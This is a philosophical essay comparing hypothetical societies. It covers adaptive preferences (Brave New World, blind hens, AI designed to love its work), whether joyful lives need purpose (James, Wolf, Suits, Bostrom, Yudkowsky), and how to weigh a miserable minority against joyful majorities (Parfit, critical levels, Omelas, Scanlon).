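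Mond's best point is about the Epsilon, because if nobody suffers from the conditioning, it is hard to say who it is unkind to. John's answer doesn't meet this point, because although he can choose unhappiness for himself, having read Shakespeare and known grief, it hardly follows that an Epsilon would be better off with lice. Cyprus is weaker evidence than Mond thinks, even within the story, because the settlers were conditioned Alphas who had learned to despise menial work. Mond also offers John only two options. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley called this a serious defect and said he would now give John a third, a community of sane and free people. John would then be choosing between D and something like A, and could reject conditioning without asking for disease.

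Mond's treatment of dissenters also counts against him. He sends them to islands and calls this a reward, because they will meet the most interesting people in the world there. So the man who knows most about both ways of life thinks people who have outgrown their conditioning are better company, which would be odd if they had lost something by outgrowing it.

### Hens that cannot see

Farmers might one day do to animals what Mond's technicians do to Epsilons. Laying hens in large flocks often peck at each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat one another. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) discusses a 1985 experiment by Ali and Cheng on hens with a mutation that makes them blind. The blind hens did not peck one another, had less damage to their feathers and combs, ate less and laid more eggs. Ali and Cheng thought they might suit commercial farms. Most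 people find the idea of farming blind hens repellent, but if the hens suffer less, it is not easy to explain what is wrong with it. The philosopher Paul Thompson calls this the blind chicken problem.

Later experiments suggest that blindness is much worse for hens than it first appeared. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks weighed less and stayed less close together. They also walked in circles and pecked at the air, behavior similar to the lion's pacing. In a follow-up study that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died, against 4% of the sighted ones. Adult hens that had been blind since hatching spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21.2% for sighted hens. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that Ali and Cheng's blind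 hens compared well only because the sighted hens in that study were doing so badly. The chickens in these studies came from different lines, so part of the difference may be genetic.

A more skilful breeder might produce blind hens that were perfectly happy. Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who did much to popularise the idea that each kind of animal has a nature, or *telos*, would allow this. He held that changing an animal's nature poses no moral problem if it makes the animal happier and harms nobody else, because the animal's interests matter, not the nature they come from. Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, suggests a rule of "conservation of welfare". Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, quotes a version that says engineered animals should be no worse off "in terms of suffering"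 than their parent stock.

That wording overlooks lost pleasure, so a hen that had lost all the pleasure of pecking would satisfy the rule as long as she didn't suffer for it. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, argues that Rollin's approach leaves out some important harms, and Kramer and Meijboom (2021) reject the removal of an animal's desire for its characteristic activities. Sandøe and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two theories of welfare. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, removing a preference does not harm the hen, since it leaves no preference unsatisfied. If welfare is pleasure, the removal may harm her a good deal, because she would have enjoyed satisfying the preference. A hedonist can therefore object to some versions of D more easily than a desire theorist can.

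Gavrell Ortiz's *Beyond Welfare* (2004) argues instead that respect for an animal's dignity gives us some reason not to stunt its normal functions, even if doing so would improve its welfare. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Sandøe and colleagues are unconvinced by objections to changes that make no difference to the animal itself, but they accept the practical objection that blind hens might remove the pressure to find a better way of keeping hens. The same objection applies to D, because nobody has much reason to build larger rooms if its people don't mind crowded ones.

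### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner's theory of wellbeing seems well suited to D. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that wellbeing is authentic happiness. He defines happiness as being satisfied with one's life, in feeling as well as in judgement, and considers it authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

A person's satisfaction is informed if learning more would not change it. Suppose a woman is happily married to a man who is secretly unfaithful. If finding out would devastate her, we can't judge how well her life is going by her present satisfaction, but we can if she wouldn't mind. Sumner lets her own priorities decide whether the truth matters, so this requirement is milder than the demand that everything she enjoys be real. Her satisfaction is autonomous if the standards behind it are her own, rather than the result of indoctrination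 or an upbringing that erodes her ability to question them. Sumner presumes that people are right about their own lives unless we have grounds to think otherwise.

In D we do have grounds for doubting the people's satisfaction, so Sumner would not take it at face value. His theory is less helpful about how else to judge how well they are doing. The woman in D may still be doing well, just as a room may still be warm when its thermometer is faulty. It would be very odd to say that an evening of singing with her neighbours does her no good because of how she came to like singing.

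### Testing D

Somebody shaped the desires of the people in D to fit what was available. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't settle the matter. A man whose father bullied him into medical school may turn out to love being a doctor. Colburn would ask whether the influence had to stay hidden to work. Nobody deceives the people of D, so perhaps teachers tell every child, "We brought you up to like small rooms because there aren't many large ones." If they like the rooms anyway, the influence didn't have to be hidden. But openness does little to protect them if their upbringing also removed their ability to care how their desires arose. An Epsilon in *Brave New World* could learn how he was made content to operate a lift and still not object.

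So we also need to know whether people would keep their desires if they understood the alternatives and their own history. The year in A, which would test the influence of habit, is harder to interpret here. A woman who arrives with her old desires may find A noisy and full of things she doesn't want. If somebody first gives her the desires of people in A, she will probably stay, but her choice will show only that the new desires suit A. A fairer trial would let her curiosity grow slowly, if it can, and let her go home whenever she liked. If most visitors understood what A offered and still went home, it would be hard to argue that they were wrong.

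The remaining test is whether the shaping closed off goods that people could have had. Sandøe and colleagues note that blinding a sighted chicken would take something from it, while a chicken bred to be blind has lost nothing, since it would never have existed with sight. Huxley's Epsilons are more like the sighted chicken, because technicians cut the oxygen supply of embryos that could have grown up clever. If D stunts its children in school, it likewise takes something from each of them. If its founders instead chose which people would exist, so that nobody capable of wanting more was ever conceived, no one in D has lost anything, though one could still think the world contains less value than it might have.

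How much has been lost in either case depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist will say that the woman in D has lost nothing compared with the people in A, since they are all at +80, unless wider interests would have raised her above that. An objective list theorist will say that she is worse off because she lacks knowledge and liberty, however cheerful she is.

These tests separate versions of D that score alike on the scale. In one version, parents teach their children to enjoy walking, cheap food and one another's company, and the children can leave, read anything and change their minds. In another, teachers make sure that the children never ask for a book. The first is close to A and may be just as good. The second is worse on any list theory that counts knowledge as a good, and on Sumner's theory we can't judge how well its people are doing from their own satisfaction.

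### Everyone's desires come from somewhere

A defender of D can reply that nobody chooses their desires from scratch. Evolution made people want sugar, sex and the approval of others, whether or not these were good for them. Parents, schools and advertisers shaped their desires further. The people of A enjoy freedom and friendship because of how they grew up, so if shaping people's desires spoils their joy, it spoils the joy of people in A too.

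The reply comes up in debates about whether to design AI systems that would love working for people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Robert Long grants that many listeners find willing servants even creepier than unwilling ones. But he says that in some sense none of us choose our desires. He adds that servitude has always needed lies and threats because human servants have had to override much of what they naturally want. A mind with no resistance to the work would not be making that sacrifice. Long also imagines a banner across the sky announcing that our world's creators make money whenever we see friends, eat well, make art or do science. He suggests that if they offered us a way out, we wouldn't know what to want instead.

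Long's example supports the defender up to a point. We could learn that somebody had shaped our desires for profit and reasonably carry on as before. But the desires in his example are broad. People who want friends, art and science can keep discovering new things to enjoy, and can use what they learn to criticise the arrangement. We would have more to complain about if we learned from the banner that somebody had made us indifferent to music to save money on instruments.

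Some critics think the real difference is that somebody shaped the people of D on purpose. Suppose a landslide cuts off a valley, and over many generations its people stop wanting anything they can't get there. If they end up living and feeling exactly like the people of D, it is hard to see why they would be any better off. A planner who shapes people for his own convenience does deserve blame, and people who depend on him have reason to fear what he might do next. But neither point makes the joy they feel now worth less to them.

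The remaining difference is one of degree. Long mentions that many people feel it is wrong to raise a child to enjoy chess and make sure she never likes any other game. Many parents in A will push chess on their daughters, some of whom will love it all their lives. But a girl in A can get bored of chess at fifteen, join a band and tell her parents they were wrong to push her, while in the worst version of D her counterpart would never notice that there were other games.

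## Whether joyful lives also need purpose and achievement

The girl in A who gives up chess for a band can try whatever she likes. But suppose machines write and play better songs than any band, and also cook, build, teach and cure better than people do. Then nobody needs her music or anything else she might do. Her joy is real, she knows the truth about her life, and nobody has trained her to want little, but we can still wonder whether what she does has any point.

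In A as first described, 500 million people are miserable, and helping them would give everyone else plenty to do. To isolate the question of purpose, we can assume for now that machines already do everything anyone could do to help the miserable people.

### James at Chautauqua

The American philosopher and psychologist William James once visited a place a little like A. In the last lecture of *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*, he describes the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake, a town of several thousand people with a college, a chorus of 700, every kind of sport and a popular lecture every day. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day out of curiosity and liked it so much that he stayed for a week.

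He was therefore astonished to feel relieved when he left. Chautauqua now seemed tame and second-rate, and he wanted something savage, even something as bad as a massacre. He decided that the place lacked "precipitousness", by which he meant strength, strenuousness, intensity and danger. People watching life like to see a struggle, and at Chautauqua the struggle was over. He could remember seeing only the lecturers and ball players sweat.

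On the train to Buffalo, James saw a workman high up on an iron building and realised that he had been wishing for heroism like a spectator while people all around him were showing courage on bridges, on freight trains and in mines. For a while he agreed with Tolstoy that labourers led the most genuine lives. But then he considered Walter Wyckoff, who had joined a gang of unskilled labourers on a demolition job and described their lives as "hard, barren, hopeless". These men struggled all day, but James thought most of them lacked an ideal. Wyckoff wanted to understand the men he worked with, and James thought this ideal gave his work a significance that theirs usually didn't have.

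Ideals aren't enough either, because a professor can have hundreds of them and never work toward any of them. James concluded that a life is significant when someone pursues an ideal with courage and endurance. He thought people would have the chance to do this in any circumstances, and conceded that the visitors at Chautauqua probably had inner struggles he couldn't see.

James's conclusion is much more favorable to A than his first reaction was. A woman in A who works for years to sing a difficult part has an ideal and makes an effort for it, although nobody needs her singing. James was also asking what earns the admiration of outsiders, and a life they find dull may still be good for the person living it. If the people of A were as bored as James was at Chautauqua, they wouldn't be at +80, so if they are at +80, his relief at leaving is better evidence about him than about their lives.

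### Wolf and the worthless passion

James thought that what could be an ideal for a person depended on that person's own life. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) sets a stricter standard. She thinks meaning arises when people love something worthy of love and actively engage with it. A nurse who is bored by her patients doesn't meet this standard, although her work is valuable. A man who passionately solves sudokus all day doesn't meet it either, because sudokus aren't worth that much passion.

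Wolf treats meaning as a kind of value separate from happiness and morality. Her examples include staying up all night to sew a daughter's butterfly costume so that the wings stick out at the right angle. She does this out of love, not because she thinks it is best for her or because she has a duty to do it.

She also distinguishes fulfilment from other good feelings. A hot fudge sundae can give someone intense pleasure without fulfilling them, while writing a book or caring for a sick friend may be fulfilling but extremely stressful. Someone with plenty of such pleasures as the sundae might still feel that something was missing.

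One of Wolf's examples is a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. Even if he is at +80 and will stay there, his life lacks meaning on Wolf's view, because his copies are worth nothing to anybody. She realises that many people will be reluctant to say this about a harmless man who is enjoying himself, so she turns to Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, though it always rolls down again. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods later took pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones more than anything else.

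Taylor thought Sisyphus would then have an exceptionally good life. Wolf disagrees, because nothing ever comes of his efforts. She even thinks the substance makes him worse off in one respect. She can imagine it working only by making him see something in stone rolling that isn't there, or by dulling his mind so that he no longer notices how futile his task is.

Being useful wouldn't be enough to make Sisyphus's life meaningful, on Wolf's view. If his stone scared away vultures that would otherwise terrorise a nearby town, but he neither knew this nor cared about the town, she thinks it would add no meaning to his life. Her view therefore resembles the composite view Parfit described, on which enjoyment and its object are worth much more together than apart.

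There seems to be a third way to enjoy rolling a stone, however. Weightlifters know that the weight will be back on the floor in a few seconds. They enjoy the strain and like getting stronger, and nobody thinks they are deluded or stupid. If Sisyphus enjoys his stone as they enjoy their weights, it is harder to pity him for its futility. We might still pity him because he has no friends and nothing else to do. The man who copies *War and Peace* may be missing a great deal for the same reason, and he would miss less if he copied only in the mornings and spent the afternoons with his brother.

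It is also hard to say which passions are worthy. Wolf counts philosophy and basketball, but not sudoku, as having value that doesn't depend on one's own interest in them. Yet throwing a ball through a hoop doesn't obviously do the world more good than filling in a grid. The difference may be that basketball needs teammates and a wider range of skills. If basketball is worthy, though, a meaningful life doesn't have to produce anything people need. The people of A could then have meaningful lives by Wolf's standard even if machines did all the work.

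### A utopia of games

In *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people with every need met would spend their time playing games. His hero is Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and then starves in winter. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes the Grasshopper's case against the ants. He argues that prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, and that ideally they would never have to. Prudence, like preventive medicine, would succeed completely if it were no longer needed. So even the ants should want to know how to live once the work is finished.

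Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". If golfers only wanted the ball in the hole, they would carry it there. They accept the rule against carrying it because they want to play golf. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole can't win, because winning requires getting it there within the rules.

This makes games well suited to a world without needs. Better technology makes most goals easier to reach, but a game's difficulty comes from rules the players choose to keep. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article on the work of the Suits scholar Deborah Vossen, describes a telepathic button that meets every need of the people in Suits's utopia. When they are bored, the button can give them only a game.

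The claim that only games would be left seems too strong, since people would still talk, swim and fall in love. A cellist in A could ask a machine to play the piece for her, so Suits might say that she turns music into a game by insisting on using her own hands. But she may play simply because she likes playing the cello, not as an inefficient way to get the sound.

Suits includes objections to his own view from a character called Skepticus, who says that people don't want to be entirely grasshoppers or entirely ants, and that labour is valuable because it lets us play. The Grasshopper replies that the only argument against his way of life is that, at present, anyone who doesn't work will die. This reply is much stronger in A, where nobody would starve, than in Aesop's field. But it doesn't answer the first part of the objection, since some people might want to do useful work even if they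 could live without it.

The Grasshopper also suspects that everyone is already playing games without knowing it, including carpenters who believe they are just doing their jobs. Carpenters in utopia who think that only useful work is worthwhile may no longer find life worth living if they realise that nobody needs their houses. If they convince themselves that people do need the houses, they will be living in an illusion, rather like the people of B. Research Outreach calls this the "oblivion-delusion paradox". Vossen thinks the Grasshopper's vision of a utopia built on "really magnificent games" may offer a way out.

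The paradox arises only for people who think an activity must be necessary to be worthwhile. A surgeon who has saved lives for thirty years may well find golf a poor substitute. Her granddaughter, who grew up after people stopped needing surgeons, may not see the problem. Someone could call the granddaughter's contentment an adaptive preference, but she can still study surgery and want almost anything, and the only thing she can't have is a world that depends on her.

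In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) objects that we can't imagine a culture in which nobody needs to do anything, or the games its members would play. He concludes that we have no good reason to accept Suits's claim that a life of such games is the ideal of human existence. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) generalizes Yorke's argument. It argues that a vision of utopia can motivate people only if it is intelligible, which requires some clear sense of how to get there from here, and that the utopia of games is not intelligible.

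This is a good reason not to be confident that games are the ideal. It is a weaker objection to A, because A only has to be good, and its people could start with the games we already have. Video games are fun even though medieval peasants couldn't have imagined them. Yorke still keeps a revised version of Suits's utopia as a guide to how we should play and design games now. *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) goes further and argues that the best life is one played as a game, in particular an open-ended role-playing game.

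The Marginalian's August 2026 essay also sides with Suits. It presents the Grasshopper's vision as an antidote to the "cult of achievement" and describes reading, science and art as games. This makes the idea attractive, but it stretches the word "game". Yorke complains that the historian Johan Huizinga saw games in trade, art and war, and that if everything is a game, we learn nothing about something by calling it a game. The same complaint applies to the essay, because if the surgeon was playing a game all along, we can no longer say what she loses when she has to take up golf.

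### Bostrom's solved world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom looks more closely at what would be lost. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a "solved world", where technology is so advanced that people have hardly any practical reason to do anything for themselves. He discusses it in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. Bostrom thinks a solved world would most likely come about through AI, although he says it could in principle exist without AI.

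He compares practical necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Without these necessities, people might lose their shape and become "pleasure blobs". He defines purpose as having something worthwhile to achieve that takes effort over time and draws on several of one's abilities. In a solved world, there would nearly always be a shortcut, in hobbies as well as jobs. Someone who wanted to get fit, learn a subject or redecorate a room could have the result without the effort. Even friendship might be affected. Greenberg mentions a friend who still prefers to talk to him about her problems but would rather replace some of her other friends with an AI.

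Bostrom then asks what could still be good in such a world, adding one kind of value at a time. He sets aside the removal of suffering, though he thinks it might be reason enough to want such a world. He begins with pleasure, which he says might be the most important single thing. He suspects that people who look down on pleasure would change their minds if they tried the kinds advanced technology could provide.

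Bostrom then adds what he calls experience texture. People could take their pleasure in beauty, in understanding something true or in admiring what is good, as they do in some traditional ideas of heaven. They would still only be contemplating things, so he next adds activity. Some activities may be valuable in themselves, and people could give themselves a reason to do them by adopting artificial purposes, as golfers do. The goal would have to include a rule against shortcuts. So far his answer is close to Suits's, although pleasure and contemplation play a larger part in it.

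Finally, social and cultural ties could provide purposes that people haven't simply invented for themselves. If you care about what your friend wants, and she wants you to do something yourself, a machine can't do it for you. In Greenberg's example, a couple might be disappointed to learn that their friend had left their wedding speech entirely to an AI, even if the speech was very good. Traditions can work similarly, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals wouldn't really be keeping them up. Bostrom also thinks people would notice "quiet" values that urgent problems now obscure, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape.

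Bostrom suggests that people could deliberately adopt wishes in order to give their friends a purpose. He admits that the simplest version is a bit hokey. If everyone did it, people would be busy fulfilling wishes invented to give them something to do. But most of what friends and relatives want from each other isn't invented for that reason. A boy who wants his father to come to his concert isn't trying to give his father a purpose, and a machine that clapped louder couldn't take his father's place. Wolf's daughter might also prefer the slightly crooked wings that her mother sewed.

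So people in a solved version of A could still need one another to do things, as long as they cared who did them. If they came to prefer artificial companions, they would need one another less. Bostrom doesn't assume that this would be bad, and wonders whether his dislike of the idea is just typical of his generation. He says he isn't trying to sell utopia, and that people in a solved world might have to give up or rethink some of their values. Pride in being the family's breadwinner would probably be one of the first they gave up.

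### Yudkowsky on effort

Eliezer Yudkowsky is less willing than Bostrom to put pleasure first. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

He thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it. He sees no value in beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a closed room if nobody ever sees them, and he doesn't think the joy of discovery is enough without the discovery. He also cares whether people reached their happy state through their own efforts. He wants a life that is complicated enough to be challenging, not one that only feels complicated.

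In his later essays on "fun theory", he asks what would make life in a very good future worth living. In one of them, he considers the idea that people could play computer games once machines do all the work. Games have difficult parts, so somebody might write a program to help players through them, but it would be simpler to make the games easier. If we kept making them easier, people would end up staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN", and players evidently want to do more than win.

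Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that are good to achieve from goals that are good to pursue. Suppose a researcher would happily spend twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, and an alien offers to sell her one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky says she should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun she would have had. But people who have cured everything need goals that are good to pursue. In a race, for example, it matters that the other runners are real, that you might lose, and that you use your own skill and willpower.

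The cancer example shows what was wrong with James's first reaction to Chautauqua. Nobody should preserve a disease, let alone start a massacre, to make life more interesting. Likewise, if machines could help the 500 million miserable people in A, it would be deeply wrong to switch the machines off so that volunteers could feel useful.

Yudkowsky's kind of challenge doesn't require anyone to need the result. A race has no important effects on anything outside it, but the effort and the victory are still real. He is mostly reporting what he values, so someone who would gladly take Stock's pill may not be persuaded, but his remarks about the race help explain why many people would rather finish last in a real marathon than press a button and win.

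### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can agree with nearly all of this advice and still say that purpose matters only because of how it feels. Aimless people are often bored and alienated, which feels terrible, and people absorbed in something they love feel wonderful. Wolf herself describes the advice to find your passion as a form of hedonism if its only point is to feel fulfilled, and suggests it could be an extension of Mill's view of higher pleasures. On this account, James noticed a real danger at Chautauqua, but that danger was boredom, and the people of A have escaped it if they aren't bored.

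Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defend happiness in a similar way. One argues that if we keep asking why somebody values something, the last answer must be that it makes him happy. This comes close to using "happiness" as a name for whatever people want, in which case the argument has no bearing on pleasure. Yudkowsky also points out in the essay that although we tend to do things that make us happy, it doesn't follow that happiness is our only reason for doing them.

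Another reader says that people who aim at something they consider better than happiness tend to end up happier than those who aim at happiness. If this is true, a hedonist has good reason to raise her children to care about other things, such as playing the cello, and not to teach them hedonism. It also suggests that A might need purposes to stay at +80, whatever theory of wellbeing is correct. But it doesn't show whether a purpose adds anything for someone already at +80.

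### Two sisters at +80

To test that, imagine two sisters in A who both live to ninety at a steady +80. Over thirty years of practice, Marta learns to play all of Haydn's piano sonatas very well. She plays alone, and a machine could play them better. Jana swims, eats well and laughs a lot, and never attempts anything difficult. They have equally good friends, and neither is mistaken about anything important.

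On Bentham's view, their lives are equally good for them. A desire theorist could agree if Jana never wanted to achieve anything, but would say she is slightly worse off if she sometimes wishes she had learned an instrument. An objective list theorist who counts achievement as a good will say Marta's life is better. Wolf could say it has more meaning, if Haydn's music is worthy of thirty years' love. Nobody else benefits from Marta's playing, so if we prefer her life, it is less likely to be just because we think she did more for the world.

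Many people will probably choose Marta's life. But as with Boris, a choice between equally joyful lives can't show how much the achievement is worth. To find out, we could lower Marta's joy until the two lives seem equally good. Someone who stops at +75 thinks thirty years of Haydn are worth five points of joy, while someone who stops at +40 thinks they are worth forty, or half of Jana's joy.

Wolf observes that most of us would put up with a lot of stress and anxiety to pursue our passions. This may be because achievement is worth a great deal or because we expect fulfilment to feel very good, so it doesn't settle whether joyful lives also need achievement. If Marta were at +10 and dreaded every practice, it would be hard to believe that she was doing better than her sister. Jana seems to be missing something, but not nearly enough to make her life a bad one.

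Now suppose Marta is a doctor in a world without such machines, and some of her patients would have died without her. She has an achievement that nobody in a solved version of A can have. If machines had saved the same patients, the patients would have been no worse off, but Marta would have lost the chance to save them, which is a real loss for someone who wants to be useful. But to conclude that A is empty, we would have to think that achievements the world doesn't need are worth hardly anything, and few people think marathons are pointless because cars exist.

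Most people aren't indispensable at work today either. When a good bus driver retires, the company hires another, and the passengers get home at the same time as before. We don't say that her forty years of driving were empty. A critic could reply that somebody had to drive the bus, whereas in A nobody has to play in a band. But the other members of the girl's band want to play with her rather than a machine, so they do need her to turn up.

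## Adding up the lives when most, but not all, are joyful

The girl and her band belong to the 95% of A who are joyful. The other 5%, 500 million people, are at −60. They outnumber the population of the European Union, but we can easily overlook them when we call the society mostly joyful. How much they count against A depends on how we add good and bad lives together, and philosophers disagree about that too.

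### Averages and totals

The simplest method is to take an average:

0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 60 = 76 − 3 = 73

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 2004) states the Average Principle, on which it is better, other things being equal, if people's lives go better on average. If everyone in A were joyful, the average would be 80, so the half a billion miserable lives lower it by only seven points. The rival Total Principle compares sums, and A's sum is 730 billion points, which is 760 billion of joy minus 30 billion of misery.

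The two principles rank societies of the same size in the same order, so they give the same ranking of A, B, C and D. They can differ when people are added. A billion extra people at +70 would raise A's total but lower its average, so on the Average Principle they would make things worse, even if they were delighted to be alive and harmed nobody. The principle can also favour adding miserable people, since a new group at −60 would raise the average in a world where everyone else is at −80. Parfit notes that, on this principle, it could even be best if only the Norwegians had children.

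The Total Principle avoids these results because each life adds or subtracts the same amount however well other people are doing. But it also implies that one life at +80 more than makes up for one at −60. The person at −60 gets none of that joy, so she may not accept that it makes up for her misery.

### Subtracting a critical level

Some philosophers and economists think a life has to be more than barely worth living before it improves the world. They set a critical level above zero and subtract it from each person's welfare before adding up. With a critical level of 20, a joyful person in A contributes 60 and a miserable one −80:

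0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 80 = 57 − 4 = 53

A still scores well, and it would be better than an empty world at any critical level below 73. The rule doesn't change the ranking of the four societies, because it subtracts 20 points for every person in each of them. The rule matters when we compare societies of different sizes.

The rule is attractive because it means nobody can improve the world just by filling it with people whose lives are only slightly good. Its drawback is what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Someone at +10 is glad to be alive, but counts as −10. Adding 500 million such people to A would lower the sum by 5 billion, whereas adding 50 million people at −60 would lower it by only 4 billion. So the rule implies that adding the 50 million miserable people would be better than adding the 500 million mildly happy ones.

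Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, also objects to the sharpness of the line, because it is hard to believe that tiny differences between lives could matter so much. Two lives might differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain, with one just above the critical level and the other just below it. Yet enough lives like the first would be better than any given number of wonderful lives, while enough like the second would be worse than any given number of awful ones.

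John Broome and others replace the single level with a range. One population is then at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range. If neither population meets that test, they are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. With a range from 0 to 40, A would still be better than an empty world, but A and a much larger, less happy society might be incommensurable.

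### Giving suffering more weight

A critical level applies to the miserable people in A just as it does to everyone else. Another approach multiplies suffering by some weight before subtracting it. If the weight is *w*, the average in A is 76 − 3*w*. With a weight of 10, the average is still +46, but once the weight exceeds about 25, the average turns negative and A is worse than an empty world.

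One reason to give the worst lives extra weight is that we usually think it more urgent to help someone in agony than to make a happy person happier. But the −60 is already meant to measure how bad these lives are for the people living them, so adding weight because agony is so bad may count their suffering twice.

We can test a weight by imagining one person who spends nineteen of every twenty days at +80 and the other at −60. Her life has the same mixture as A. Anyone who would gladly live it must think the weight is below 25, at least within one life. But she has nineteen good days to look forward to, whereas in A all the bad days fall to the same people. That seems a good reason for a higher weight when the suffering and the joy belong to different people, though not obviously for a weight as high as 25.

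There may be no exact weight to give suffering against joy. Thornley defends the view that exchange rates between good and bad things are often imprecise. If every acceptable weight lies between 2 and 10, A is better than an empty world. If the acceptable weights run from 10 to 40, A and the empty world are incommensurable. Getting the weight wrong could be a serious mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future society might let some suffering continue out of respect for people's autonomy, which could make the future much worse if suffering should weigh extremely heavily.

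Some people think no amount of joy can make up for severe suffering, because joy elsewhere does nothing for the person who is suffering. But then no percentage of joyful people is high enough. If only one man suffered instead of 500 million, and everyone else in A were at +80, A would still be worse than an empty planet. This view also makes it hard to see how having children could ever be a good risk, since every child has some chance of a terrible life.

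Parfit makes a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, the more extreme view that only suffering matters. That view implies that the painless destruction of all life on Earth would be the best outcome. A defender can't reply that nobody could bring this about, because she would still have to regret that nobody can. The milder view allows for headaches and disappointments, but it needs a threshold for severe suffering. If −60 counts as severe and −59 doesn't, whether a whole world is worth having depends on a tiny difference in how someone feels.

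All these results depend on joy in A being worth its full +80. Earlier sections gave reasons to think that joy in B, C or D might be worth less. The table shows what happens if we discount the joy but not the misery, using the illustrative truth factors of 0.5 and 0.1 for society B.

| Value of each joyful life | Average | Average with a critical level of 20 | Weight at which suffering cancels the joy |
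|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 73 | 53 | About 25 |
| 40 | 35 | 15 | About 13 |
| 8 | 4.6 | −15.4 | About 2.5 |

If deceived joy is worth only a tenth as much as real joy, even a modest concern for suffering is enough to make B worse than nothing. But a factor of 0.1 looked too low for other reasons, and with a factor of 0.5, B is still much better than nothing unless suffering counts for about thirteen times as much as joy.

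### Why the 5% suffer

The description of A doesn't explain why 500 million people are miserable. They might have an incurable disease that machines already treat as well as possible. Or everyone else's happiness might depend on their misery. The sums are the same in both cases, but most of us would feel very differently about the two societies.

Ursula K. Le Guin's short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes the second kind of society. Omelas is a beautiful, joyful city with a child locked in a small, filthy basement room. The child is hungry, frightened and alone. Everyone in Omelas knows that their happiness would vanish if anyone comforted the child or let it out. Most people are horrified when they first see the child, but in time they accept the arrangement, telling themselves that the child is too damaged to enjoy freedom. A few leave the city and never come back.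 Le Guin took the idea from William James, who had imagined millions of people living in bliss on condition that one lost soul was tortured.

Suppose that Omelas has 100,000 people at +80 and that the child is at −60. The average is above 79.99, compared with 73 in A. By every rule so far except the last, Omelas is a better place per person than A, even if the people of A are innocent and its misery is just bad luck. Yet many readers would rather defend A. They seem to object to what the people of Omelas are doing to the child, which no average can measure.

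We can accept that objection without deciding that Omelas is the worse outcome. Parfit distinguishes whether one outcome is worse than another from whether someone has acted wrongly. If you had to be born into one of these societies without knowing who you would be, Omelas would be a far safer choice. Leaving it does nothing for the child. A welfarist will say that the outcome is very good even though the people of Omelas behave terribly. Someone who agrees with Ross that it matters who gets the pleasure and pain can say that the injustice also makes the outcome worse, though it is hard to say by how much.

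### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is closer to ordinary life. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes it from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to go.

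Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching the football. Adding up pleasures and pains can't guarantee that conclusion, because if fifteen minutes of football is worth anything to each viewer, enough viewers will outweigh Jones's pain. Multiplying his pain by 25 only multiplies the number of viewers needed by 25.

Bertram doubted, not very seriously, that most people would share Scanlon's conviction. A reader of his post objected that rescuing Jones prevents a harm, while the viewers only miss a benefit. That difference may explain part of our reaction. Another reader joked that half-time usually lasts about fifteen minutes. A decent engineer would check for such a break, and the people of A should likewise check whether they really have to choose between their joy and other people's misery.

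Scanlon originally answered by comparing people's objections one at a time. Jones's objection to an hour of shocks is much stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so he should be spared the shocks. But by this method, five people stranded on one rock have no stronger claim to rescue than one person stranded on another. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's 2002 remark that this part of his book had seemed to him the least satisfactory.

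Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now says it was a mistake to rule out adding people's reasons together. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five. The one person's reason to want rescue balances the reason of one of the five, but nothing balances the reasons of the other four. So the one person could not reasonably reject a rule requiring the rescuer to save the five.

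Scanlon argues that this does not let the football fans' enjoyment outweigh the case for rescuing Jones, because their enjoyment is irrelevant to whether to rescue him, so there is nothing to add up. Their enjoyment is relevant when the company schedules routine maintenance, which it should do when few people are watching. He admits that whether a reason is relevant is broadly a moral question, which makes his theory less useful as an explanation of morality. He also has no general account of when many small burdens outweigh a few large ones.

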